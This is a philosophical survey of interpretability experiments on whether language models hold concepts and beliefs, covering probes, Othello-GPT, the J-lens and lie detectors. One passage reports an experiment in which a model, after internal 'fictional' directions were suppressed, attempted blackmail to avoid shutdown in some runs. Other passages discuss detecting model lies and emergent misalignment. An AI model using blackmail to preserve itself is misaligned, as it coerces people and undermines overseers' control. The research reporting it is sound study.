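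A robot can act, but it might do so without inference. If it fetches an umbrella whenever its camera detects falling drops, it is more like the thermostat than like Mara. It would be more like Mara if it left the umbrella behind on learning that the car was in a garage under the house, and if it stopped reporting rain once it found the sprinkler. The robot's design also matters. When a language model writes "fetch the umbrella" and a separate controller moves the arm, one component draws the conclusion and another acts on it. In a model trained as a whole, the same internal state could be involved in both the inference and the action.

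## Experiments that read and alter concepts inside networks

A robot could draw the right conclusions about rain and fetch the umbrella without containing any single state that meant rain. Watching its behaviour would not show whether it had such a state, as the case of Clever Hans suggests. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) recounts how investigators tested him with and without blinkers, with and without a crowd, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answer. Only the questioner's knowledge seemed to matter, so Hans was apparently responding to unintended cues from people.

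Grzankowski thinks language models call for the same suspicion. When a child or a crow passes a test of intelligence, we already know that its brain resembles ours in relevant ways. We don't know this about a model trained on much of the internet, so he recommends studying how it arrives at its answers. Researchers can do this more thoroughly with a network than anyone could with Hans, because they can record every activation, change one and run the same text again.

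### A test with grammatical number

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned theories of representation into a procedure for such studies. On her account, a state represents a property if it carries information about it, the network uses that information for a task, and the state can misrepresent it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches each condition to an experiment. For example, to choose the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are", the model has to track whether "keys" is plural.

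The experimenter first trains a probe to tell singular from plural subjects. Suppose a layer computes the vector (2, 1) for "keys", and the probe has learned the weights 0.6 and 0.8. Its reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and a positive reading means plural. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about number, but the rest of the network might not use it. A complicated probe might also learn to work out the number itself, so experimenters often check how well the same kind of probe does on an untrained network.

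The second step is to erase what the probe reads. Subtracting the probe's direction from the vector leaves (0.8, −0.6), which gives a reading of zero. If the model then has trouble choosing between "are" and "is", it was using the information. Any damage might make the model worse, so erasing a random direction of the same size is a useful control. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) applied this method to BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and found that BERT chose verb forms less accurately as the edits removed more information about number. BERT also encoded grammatical number separately for nouns and verbs.

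Third, the experimenter flips the reading. The vector (−0.4, −2.2) gives −2, so the model should now write "is". A flip should cause the specific mistake the experimenter predicted, whereas general damage could cause many kinds. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) used vectors altered in this way to change where BERT's activations indicated that a relative clause began and ended. BERT's choice of verb changed as English grammar predicts.

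The last step is to examine mistakes the model makes without interference. Suppose it writes "The keys to the cabinet is". If the probe reads plural, the fault is elsewhere in the network. If it reads singular, the experimenter can correct the internal value and see whether the model then produces the right verb. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues made corrections like this in an older type of network in 2018, and its accuracy improved, which suggests that some of its errors came from a wrong internal value.

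Calling the value *wrong* assumes that the state is supposed to track the subject. If it is supposed to track the nearest noun, "singular" is correct for "cabinet" and the network's mistake was to rely on that value. We can't tell from the experiment which description is right without a theory of function. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. This may be reasonable for a general notion of representation, but a judgement must be something that can be false, so evidence of misrepresentation is useful here.

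*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding ties representation to particular tasks, which makes it less general. A concept has to be available for more than one task, so a state that BERT used only to choose verb forms could pass Harding's test without being a concept of plurality. It would be a better candidate if it also helped the model choose between "it" and "they".

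### The Othello board

Other experiments applied the same approach to the board game Othello instead of grammar. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million computer-generated games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. It did almost as well on games with an opening move that the researchers had removed from its training data, so it had not just memorised games.

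Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, but a more complicated one was wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. They also edited the activations so that the probe read a different colour for one disc. The model's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that board.

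Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe worked well after all if it distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The network was tracking something like "mine" and "theirs", whereas Li and colleagues had looked for black and white.

In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that the network seemed to work out the board from many local rules rather than one general procedure for flipping trapped discs. One rule might apply only when someone has just played on a particular square and a few neighbouring squares are occupied. Together, the rules give the right board in nearly every position.

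Othello-GPT is a good example of what Sellars called picturing. The relations among its states match the relations among the discs, the moves cause those states, and the states guide what the network does next. It is a weaker example of concepts, because a person who understands what a trapped disc is can apply the idea anywhere on the board, whereas a collection of local rules has to cover each part separately.

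### Binding names to places

The board has a fixed position for every disc, but a sentence can connect any name with any place. After "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", a model has to keep track of who lives where. In a paper first released in 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that models do this by adding a kind of tag, a *binding vector*, to the vectors for the name and the place that belong together.

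For example, suppose Alice is (3, 1, 0) and Bob is (1, 3, 0), and the tags for the first and second pairs are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Adding the tags to the names gives (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, −1). France has a tag matching Alice's, and Thailand has one matching Bob's. If an experimenter swaps the tags on the names, they become (3, 1, −1) and (1, 3, 1), and the model should answer that Alice lives in Thailand. Real activation vectors are much longer, but Feng and Steinhardt changed models' answers with edits of this kind. When they replaced Alice's vector with another person's, the model treated the new person as living in France.

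This is close to the test with Jerry and Mary, because the same part can enter a new combination and affect what the model does with that combination. The models can use addition instead of Smolensky's tensor products because each name keeps its own position in the text and its vector doesn't get mixed with the others.

A second study followed the development of binding during training. Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs that give variables either a number or the value of another variable. A simplified program might contain these lines:

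1. a = 5
2. c = 2
3. b = a
4. d = b

To find the value of d, the network has to trace d to b, b to a, and a to 5, ignoring c. The chains in the study were up to four steps long. At first the network output random numbers. It then used a shortcut that favoured values from early in the program, and eventually it learned to follow the chains. Interventions indicated that it used the vectors at different positions as memory and attention to move information between them.

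Both studies provide evidence of two of the six features of a language of thought, discrete constituents and role–filler independence. They provide less evidence of predicate–argument structure, because a matching tag links Alice to France without specifying that she *lives* there. In 2024, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt combined such tags with probes for names and attributes. From the activations for "Greg is a nurse", they could read out the proposition that Greg works as a nurse. Of these experiments, this came closest to finding a whole inner sentence, although the researchers' probes supplied the form of the proposition. None of the three studies tested for logical operators.

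### Steps between question and answer

An inner sentence would also have to lead to other inner sentences. To look for this in a large model, researchers need a way to find states they haven't chosen in advance. Single units are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often train a second network instead, which rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They call each entry a *feature* and label it by examining the texts in which it is most active.

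In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model relied at least partly on an intermediate step about Texas, and the analysis suggested that it also had a stored direct link between Dallas and Austin.

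In the same study, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some features were specific to a language, but the features for smallness and for opposites were largely the same in all three. When they replaced the shared features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in each language. A state that works the same way in three languages is a better candidate for a concept of smallness than one tied to the English word.

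The researchers analysed a simplified substitute for the model, then checked their findings on the model itself. They reported satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the successful cases show that such intermediate steps occur, but not how common they are.

### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026 Lindsey's group at Anthropic published a further study, of the states that dispose a model to say particular words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, it estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer:

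$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final vector for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in the first vector affects the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions in a thousand texts. The model already converts final vectors into scores for words, so the researchers can use $J_\ell$ to find a direction for each word in its vocabulary.

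The averaging matters because a change might promote a word only in special circumstances. Suppose one change raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three texts, while another raises it by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other two. The average effects are 2 and 0, so only the first change counts as a general disposition to say "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens picked out "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the text nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, leaving everything else the same. For example, 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would become 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

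Repeating the exchange on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step changed the answer as predicted in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model seems to have used the intermediate concept before it had the answer, because exchanging the concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging the answers. This is evidence against the explanation that the exchange worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

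The researchers also tested whether the verbal directions were special. They found a pattern for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over texts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split each pattern into a verbal part, made from up to 25 word directions, and a remainder. The verbal part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variation, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 cases. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the concept from getting back into the verbal part.

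These directions were not needed for everything. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish that never named the language, and the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question:

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
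| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

An experiment on the length of a line of text had a similar result. When the model only had to continue a passage with line breaks in the right places, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how many characters the line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number written as a word, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

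Finally, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. The strongest suppression reduced accuracy on the questions with an intermediate step almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. It also did much better on arithmetic problems when it could write out the steps.

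### What outside commentators accepted

Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to a *global workspace*, which in one neuroscientific theory of consciousness makes selected information available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the two were impressed by the parallels and noted that activity along the word directions is "spiky", with a few directions standing out strongly. They would expect this of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, as they believe the human brain does.

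In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but doubt that the study establishes a single system. The representations might become available and have their effects through many separate mechanisms. The lens selects directions for their influence on what the model writes, so their large effects inside the network are not very surprising. Butlin and his co-authors still think this particular set of effects was far from predictable.

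They also object that words are a poor stand-in for concepts. A model's vocabulary can have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", which share a meaning, but no single token for "sheepdog". It also doesn't have separate tokens for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. A better inventory might therefore merge some tokens and add entries for missing concepts. The same problem makes it hard to count the thoughts a model has at one time. About 25 directions were typically active at once, but many seemed to be aspects of one idea.

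Outsiders can't inspect the weights of the Claude models, so they have to repeat the work on other models. Anthropic released code for this purpose. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These replications make it less likely that the method works only on Claude, though the figures above come from Anthropic alone.

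### Are these closer to Sellars's inner episodes?

The J-lens is used to find present states that dispose the model to produce a word, which resemble the short-lived tendencies to speak in Sellars's Verbal Behaviorism. Such states also play part of the explanatory role that Jones gave to inner utterances. When the model thinks of a spider before answering "8", that state is an unwritten intermediate step that explains the intelligent answer.

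The experiment with line lengths also fits Sellars's distinctions. A state that helps the model break the line at the right point, but that the model can't report or reason from, is more like the thermometer or the robot's tape. The count works more like a word in a language when the model can use it in an answer or a further step. On this evidence, the verbal states are closer to Sellars's inner episodes than are features that only help with grammar or layout.

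They still fall short of thoughts as Jones conceived them. He modelled thoughts on whole utterances, such as "Here is an edible object", but the lens gives only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts go together. The model may well combine them, perhaps with tags like the ones Feng and Steinhardt found, but the lens doesn't show this. The combination matters because a person can judge that the animal is a spider, or that there is a spider in the bath, but can't judge the concept *spider* by itself.

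The lens also does not distinguish between asserting, denying and supposing something. It averages over texts of every kind, and the word "spider" also appears in sentences such as "it is not a spider" and "suppose it is a spider". In one experiment, the researchers told the model to copy a sentence while thinking about something else, such as citrus fruits, and "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told the model to ignore a concept, it still sometimes appeared, though less often. These results are evidence that a concept is active, but a concept can be active without the model taking anything to be true.

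One experiment bears indirectly on force. Sonnet 4.5, in the role of an assistant, read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed the directions for about thirty such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it mentioned that the situation might be a test fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent.

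This resembles the difference between reading a report and reading a novel. A state connected with "fictional" seems to have kept the model from acting on the emails as it would on real ones, which is what Hanks would expect of a context that cancels force. But "fictional" is an ordinary concept that can also occur in suppositions, so the direction for it can't be a mark of force. The effect was also small, since in most of the altered runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons that didn't depend on whether the situation was a test.

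### From a feature to a concept

A feature that researchers label *spider* may not be the model's concept of a spider. The label is their best guess after looking at examples or at the words the feature promotes. Other labels might fit those examples equally well, such as "eight-legged animal", "thing that spins webs" or "the word 'spider'". The leg experiment does not rule out "eight-legged animal", since removing a state with that meaning could also change the answer.

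Othello-GPT has a simple encoding of the board, which records whether each piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. The labels "black" and "white" misled researchers, who found no simple encoding while they looked for those colors. Labels are guesses, but this example is encouraging because further experiments produced a better label, which led to better predictions.

The concepts researchers find also depend on the dictionary they train. When they train a larger dictionary on the same model, one feature often splits into several more specific ones, so the number of "concepts" depends partly on the dictionary's size. Features can also have gaps. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to mark words beginning with a certain letter but did not activate for a few of them. A feature for words beginning with S might not activate for "short", for instance, because a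 feature for that word activates instead. The model can still encode the fact that "short" begins with S, so the feature's lack of generality may be a fault in the dictionary and not in the model.

To count as a concept, a feature must function as one, whatever researchers label it. Anthropic found a feature in an earlier Claude model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers in 2024 made it far more active than normal, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge. This confirms that the feature was related to the bridge. But a state that makes a model mention the bridge on every occasion is like the parrot's response "This is red", and the experiment provides little evidence that the feature plays a role in inference.

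Replacing one concept with another across many questions is a more demanding test, because replacing a full concept should change all the answers that depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged pairs such as "France" and "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same with months, animals and number words. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries and worst for number words.

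These results suggest that the country directions play at least a partial inferential role, because the same edit produced a different and appropriate answer to each question. The failures are harder to interpret because most occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and the model may have been using a state that doesn't match any single word's direction. If so, a failed exchange is evidence that the direction isn't the concept, but not that the model lacks the concept.

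Concepts also have to exclude things. For Sellars, a speaker who says that a tomato is red should also be ready to deny that it is green. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it gave the number of legs on an ant, although the text still described an animal that spins webs. A person who thought of an ant there would probably notice that something was wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers kept the replacement in place at every position, which may have stopped the model from correcting itself. They also looked only at the next word. A better test would make the change once, let the model continue, and see whether it returned to "spider" because ants don't spin webs.

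## Experiments that look for belief inside language models

A list of active concepts is not enough to show what a model is thinking. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition is not enough, because the model's attitude to it also matters. If a bank's model represents that lenders often turn down a certain group, it might believe this, have it as a goal, or only be supposing it to work out what would follow.

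Chalmers therefore wants researchers to look for attitudes as well as contents, an approach he calls *propositional interpretability*. Its long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's propositional attitudes. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain move will win, then the goal of making that move. Filling in the log would require a theory of what gives a system its attitudes, and nobody has a complete one.

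He uses the word "attitude" so broadly that a thermostat counts as having a goal, and a mouse's inner map as something like a belief. Researchers can therefore start work without first settling whether AI systems have minds, but the log could then include states that aren't judgements in Sellars's sense. Most of the research so far has been about belief, and its main tool is the truth probe.

### How a truth probe works

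To train a truth probe, an experimenter gives a model many sentences that she has labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". For each sentence she records an activation vector $\phi$, usually at or near the last token, because that vector can carry information from the whole sentence. The simplest kind of probe then computes

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

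Here $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector $\phi$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe receives only this vector, not the sentence itself. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for most true sentences and close to 0 for most false ones. For example, if $\phi$ is (2, 1), $\theta$ is (1, −0.5) and $b$ is −0.5, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and $p$ is about 0.73, so the probe rates the sentence as probably true.

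In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained more complicated probes on about 6,000 statements from six subjects, testing each probe on the one subject left out of its training. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b. Probes trained only on other subjects classified 81 to 83 per cent of the scientific statements correctly. The model seemed to represent truth in much the same way whatever a sentence was about.

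### Sentences with "not"

Hardly any of these statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore negated many statements about science and companies, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes on the negated versions. They also trained new probes on the plain versions of the test sentences together with negated sentences from the other subject. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications, with the range across three layers of the model.

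| | Plain sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A probe unaffected by "not" would give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the same rating as the plain sentence, and would be right about negated scientific facts only about 18 per cent of the time. The probes' actual scores lie between these figures. They were apparently detecting a mixture of properties that accompanied truth in the plain sentences but not in the negated ones.

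Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a possible reason in 2023. In the models they studied, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities could differ between plain and negated sentences. A made-up example with two numbers per sentence shows how this could mislead a probe:

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Italy | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Italy | (1, −1) |
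| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) |

The first number tracks truth, while the second tracks whether Paris matches the country, regardless of "not". A probe trained on the two plain sentences could rely on either number. If it relied on the second, it would get both negations wrong, and if it added the two numbers, it would get zero for both negations. A probe trained on all four sentences can rely only on the first number. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) train two probes this way, modelled on work by Marks, Tegmark and Lennart Bürger.

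Other confusions are harder to remove than negation. Experimenters need sentences they can label confidently, and these are mostly settled facts. Among such sentences, the true ones are also the ones that are commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and score just as well. A probe with only two classes also has to label a statement true or false when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify flawed assumptions behind existing methods and propose a probe with more than two classes.

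### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They worried that a model trained to imitate people would repeat people's mistakes, and that human raters could not correct mistakes they shared with it. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, instead relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the correct answer to a clear question, so the probabilities of the two answers should add up to 1.

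The method turns each question into two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". It subtracts the average vector of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. It then searches for a probe that minimises

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises a probe when its two probabilities do not add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could avoid all loss by outputting 0.5 for everything.

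Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered an average of 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy stayed above 82 per cent. The model still seemed to have information that its answers no longer reflected.

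However, the loss function does not single out truth. Suppose someone adds the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each question at random. The table compares a fairly good truth probe with a probe that outputs "yes" whenever the added word is "Banana". Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities for "yes" and "no".

| Question | Truth probe | Loss | Banana probe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Banana | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.05 | 1, 0 | 0 |
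| Are spiders insects? Banana | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.05 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are whales fish? Shed | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Are bats mammals? Shed | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.05 | 0, 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the truth probe's loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. The Banana probe has no loss at all, although it gets spiders and bats wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the same is true of any yes-or-no feature of the questions. (A real probe can only approach 0 and 1, but it can come as close as it likes.)

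The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in practice. They added the two words at random to prompts about film reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. The method's accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes detected "Banana" perfectly. Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar problem without adding any words. One of their probes reached a loss of 0.003 but an accuracy of only 57 per cent. Its average output was 0.990 for plain sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect "not".

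*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages is meant to remove the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that the method then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. This assumption was often good enough in Burns and colleagues' datasets, but the logic of truth does not guarantee it.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

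A year after their negative results, the same two philosophers proposed a more positive standard. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, list four conditions, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. *Accuracy*: the readings are mostly correct on subjects where the model ought to know the answers.
2. *Coherence*: the readings obey logic and probability at least roughly, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
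3. *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
4. *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way appropriate to belief, to determine what it writes.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because they think beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if true ones help explain its success. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with the assumption that she is right about whether it is raining. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, but chose accuracy because truth is much easier to test.

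Uniformity is partly for researchers' benefit. A model could track truth differently for every subject, but researchers would then not know where to look when a new subject came up. Marks and Tegmark found two directions, which is weak evidence against uniformity, though better methods might find one representation where simple probes find several.

A story in Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper gives the reason for requiring use. A man forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them and keeps buying the wrong shares. A probe might similarly recover the truth from information that the model never uses as the truth.

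Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, the state was probably guiding the advice. The effect is harder to predict than with grammatical number because it depends on the model's aims. A model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but it writes different things than an honest model would.

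These conditions rule out the Banana probe and the uncle, but not one important alternative to belief, a state that tracks what a careful encyclopaedia would say. Such a state would be accurate, coherent and uniform, and a model trained to answer like an encyclopaedia would use it all the time. To tell this state from a belief, experimenters need texts in which the author's view differs from the model's own.

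### Truth, the model's view and the author's view

A truth probe might detect what is true, what the model takes to be true, or what the author or speaker of the text would say. Only some sentences can separate these:

| Sentence | True? | Does the model take it to be true? | Would the author say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in an atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The Sun orbits the Earth", in the role of Aristotle | No | Presumably not | Yes |
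| The wrong date of a battle, which the model has learned by mistake, in a good history book | No | Yes | No |

Most of the sentences that Azaria and Mitchell used are like the one in the atlas. Farquhar and colleagues tested something closer to the Aristotle case. They told a model that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied, then added at random that she thought a film review was positive or negative. Probes trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. The activations still formed smaller groups according to the review's content, but Alice's opinion was more prominent, so the method found that instead.

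In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes trained with labels to study models playing historical characters. In one comparison, a model played Charles Darwin, who would have accepted some falsehoods, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, but rejected others on the same topics. If the probe detects only truth, playing Darwin should not change how the two kinds of falsehood score relative to each other. If it detects the character's view, the falsehoods Darwin would have accepted should start to score as true.

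Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe's readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, on 300 answers in character for each of 15 figures. The model then almost always gave the character's name and history as its own, but the readings for falsehoods that the character accepted rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements accepted both in the character's time and today scored 0.86. Relative to their starting points, falsehoods the character would have accepted still scored higher than those he would have rejected. The role therefore somewhat affected the state that the probe detected, but not enough to make the character's errors register as true.

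Other kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training, which builds a character's outlook into the model and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself, raised the readings by 0.12. The largest change came from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. It raised the readings for false statements denying or excusing historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something only related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

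### Lie detectors and a man who thinks the Earth is flat

In that experiment the statements appeared in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers that three models wrote, half as a helpful assistant and half as characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the *default belief*, which is what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

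They then tested ten probes, including one of their own. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it gets every comparison backwards. The table gives three of the results for Llama.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
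|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Plain and negated statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Plain and negated statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A probe could score well in the first column just by detecting the prompt, because every false answer followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". When the researchers placed the correct answer after that prompt as well, several probes did much worse. The last column comes from a simpler test. The model had to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the two candidate answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The older probes had been trained on examples in which honest answers were also obedient, and all but one tended to rate "[11]" as the more truthful answer. The exception gave reversed readings in two of the other four tests.

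The new probe's training included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so the obedient answer was false. The probe learned to ignore whether the model was obeying, and it passed the other tests too. In one of them, the model played a character called Nora who privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13, and the probe's output matched the correct arithmetic rather than Nora's belief. The probe was least successful with characters from fiction.

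This is good evidence that a model playing a flat-earther still represents the Earth's shape correctly. However, it does not separate truth from what the model takes to be true, because von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. That left only questions like the Aristotle case, and none like the battle with the wrong date. Suppose a probe read "false" for a wrong date that the assistant always gives. Either the model would have better information than it uses, or the probe would be treating the model as the forecaster treats his uncle. If the probe read "true", it would be tracking the model's error, as a detector of belief should.

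It is also debatable whether the assistant's view is the model's own. On one account that Sturgeon and colleagues describe, a model is always selecting a suitable character, and the assistant is the one that developers have trained it to prefer. The default belief would then belong to a character, though a well-informed one, rather than to the model itself. Von Klinski and colleagues don't need to settle this, because a detector that reports departures from the assistant's view is useful either way. But anyone looking for a judgement has to address the question, and would need to know whether the state that the probe detects also guides the model in tasks other than talking about the Earth.

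### Supposing and reading aloud

None of these experiments included a sentence that the model was only asked to suppose. Researchers could test such a case by giving a model the words "Paris is in Italy", first as a plain statement and then after "suppose that", and taking a probe reading at "Italy" each time. A person who supposes that Paris is in Italy still believes that it is in France. If the probe reads a state that records the model's own view, it should therefore read "false" both times, and some other state would have to represent the supposition during the reasoning. If the reading changed to "true" after "suppose that", the probe would have found a marker that also appears in suppositions, and the regress argument shows that such a marker cannot be a mark of force. The test needs a falsehood because someone who supposes a truth she knows still believes it.

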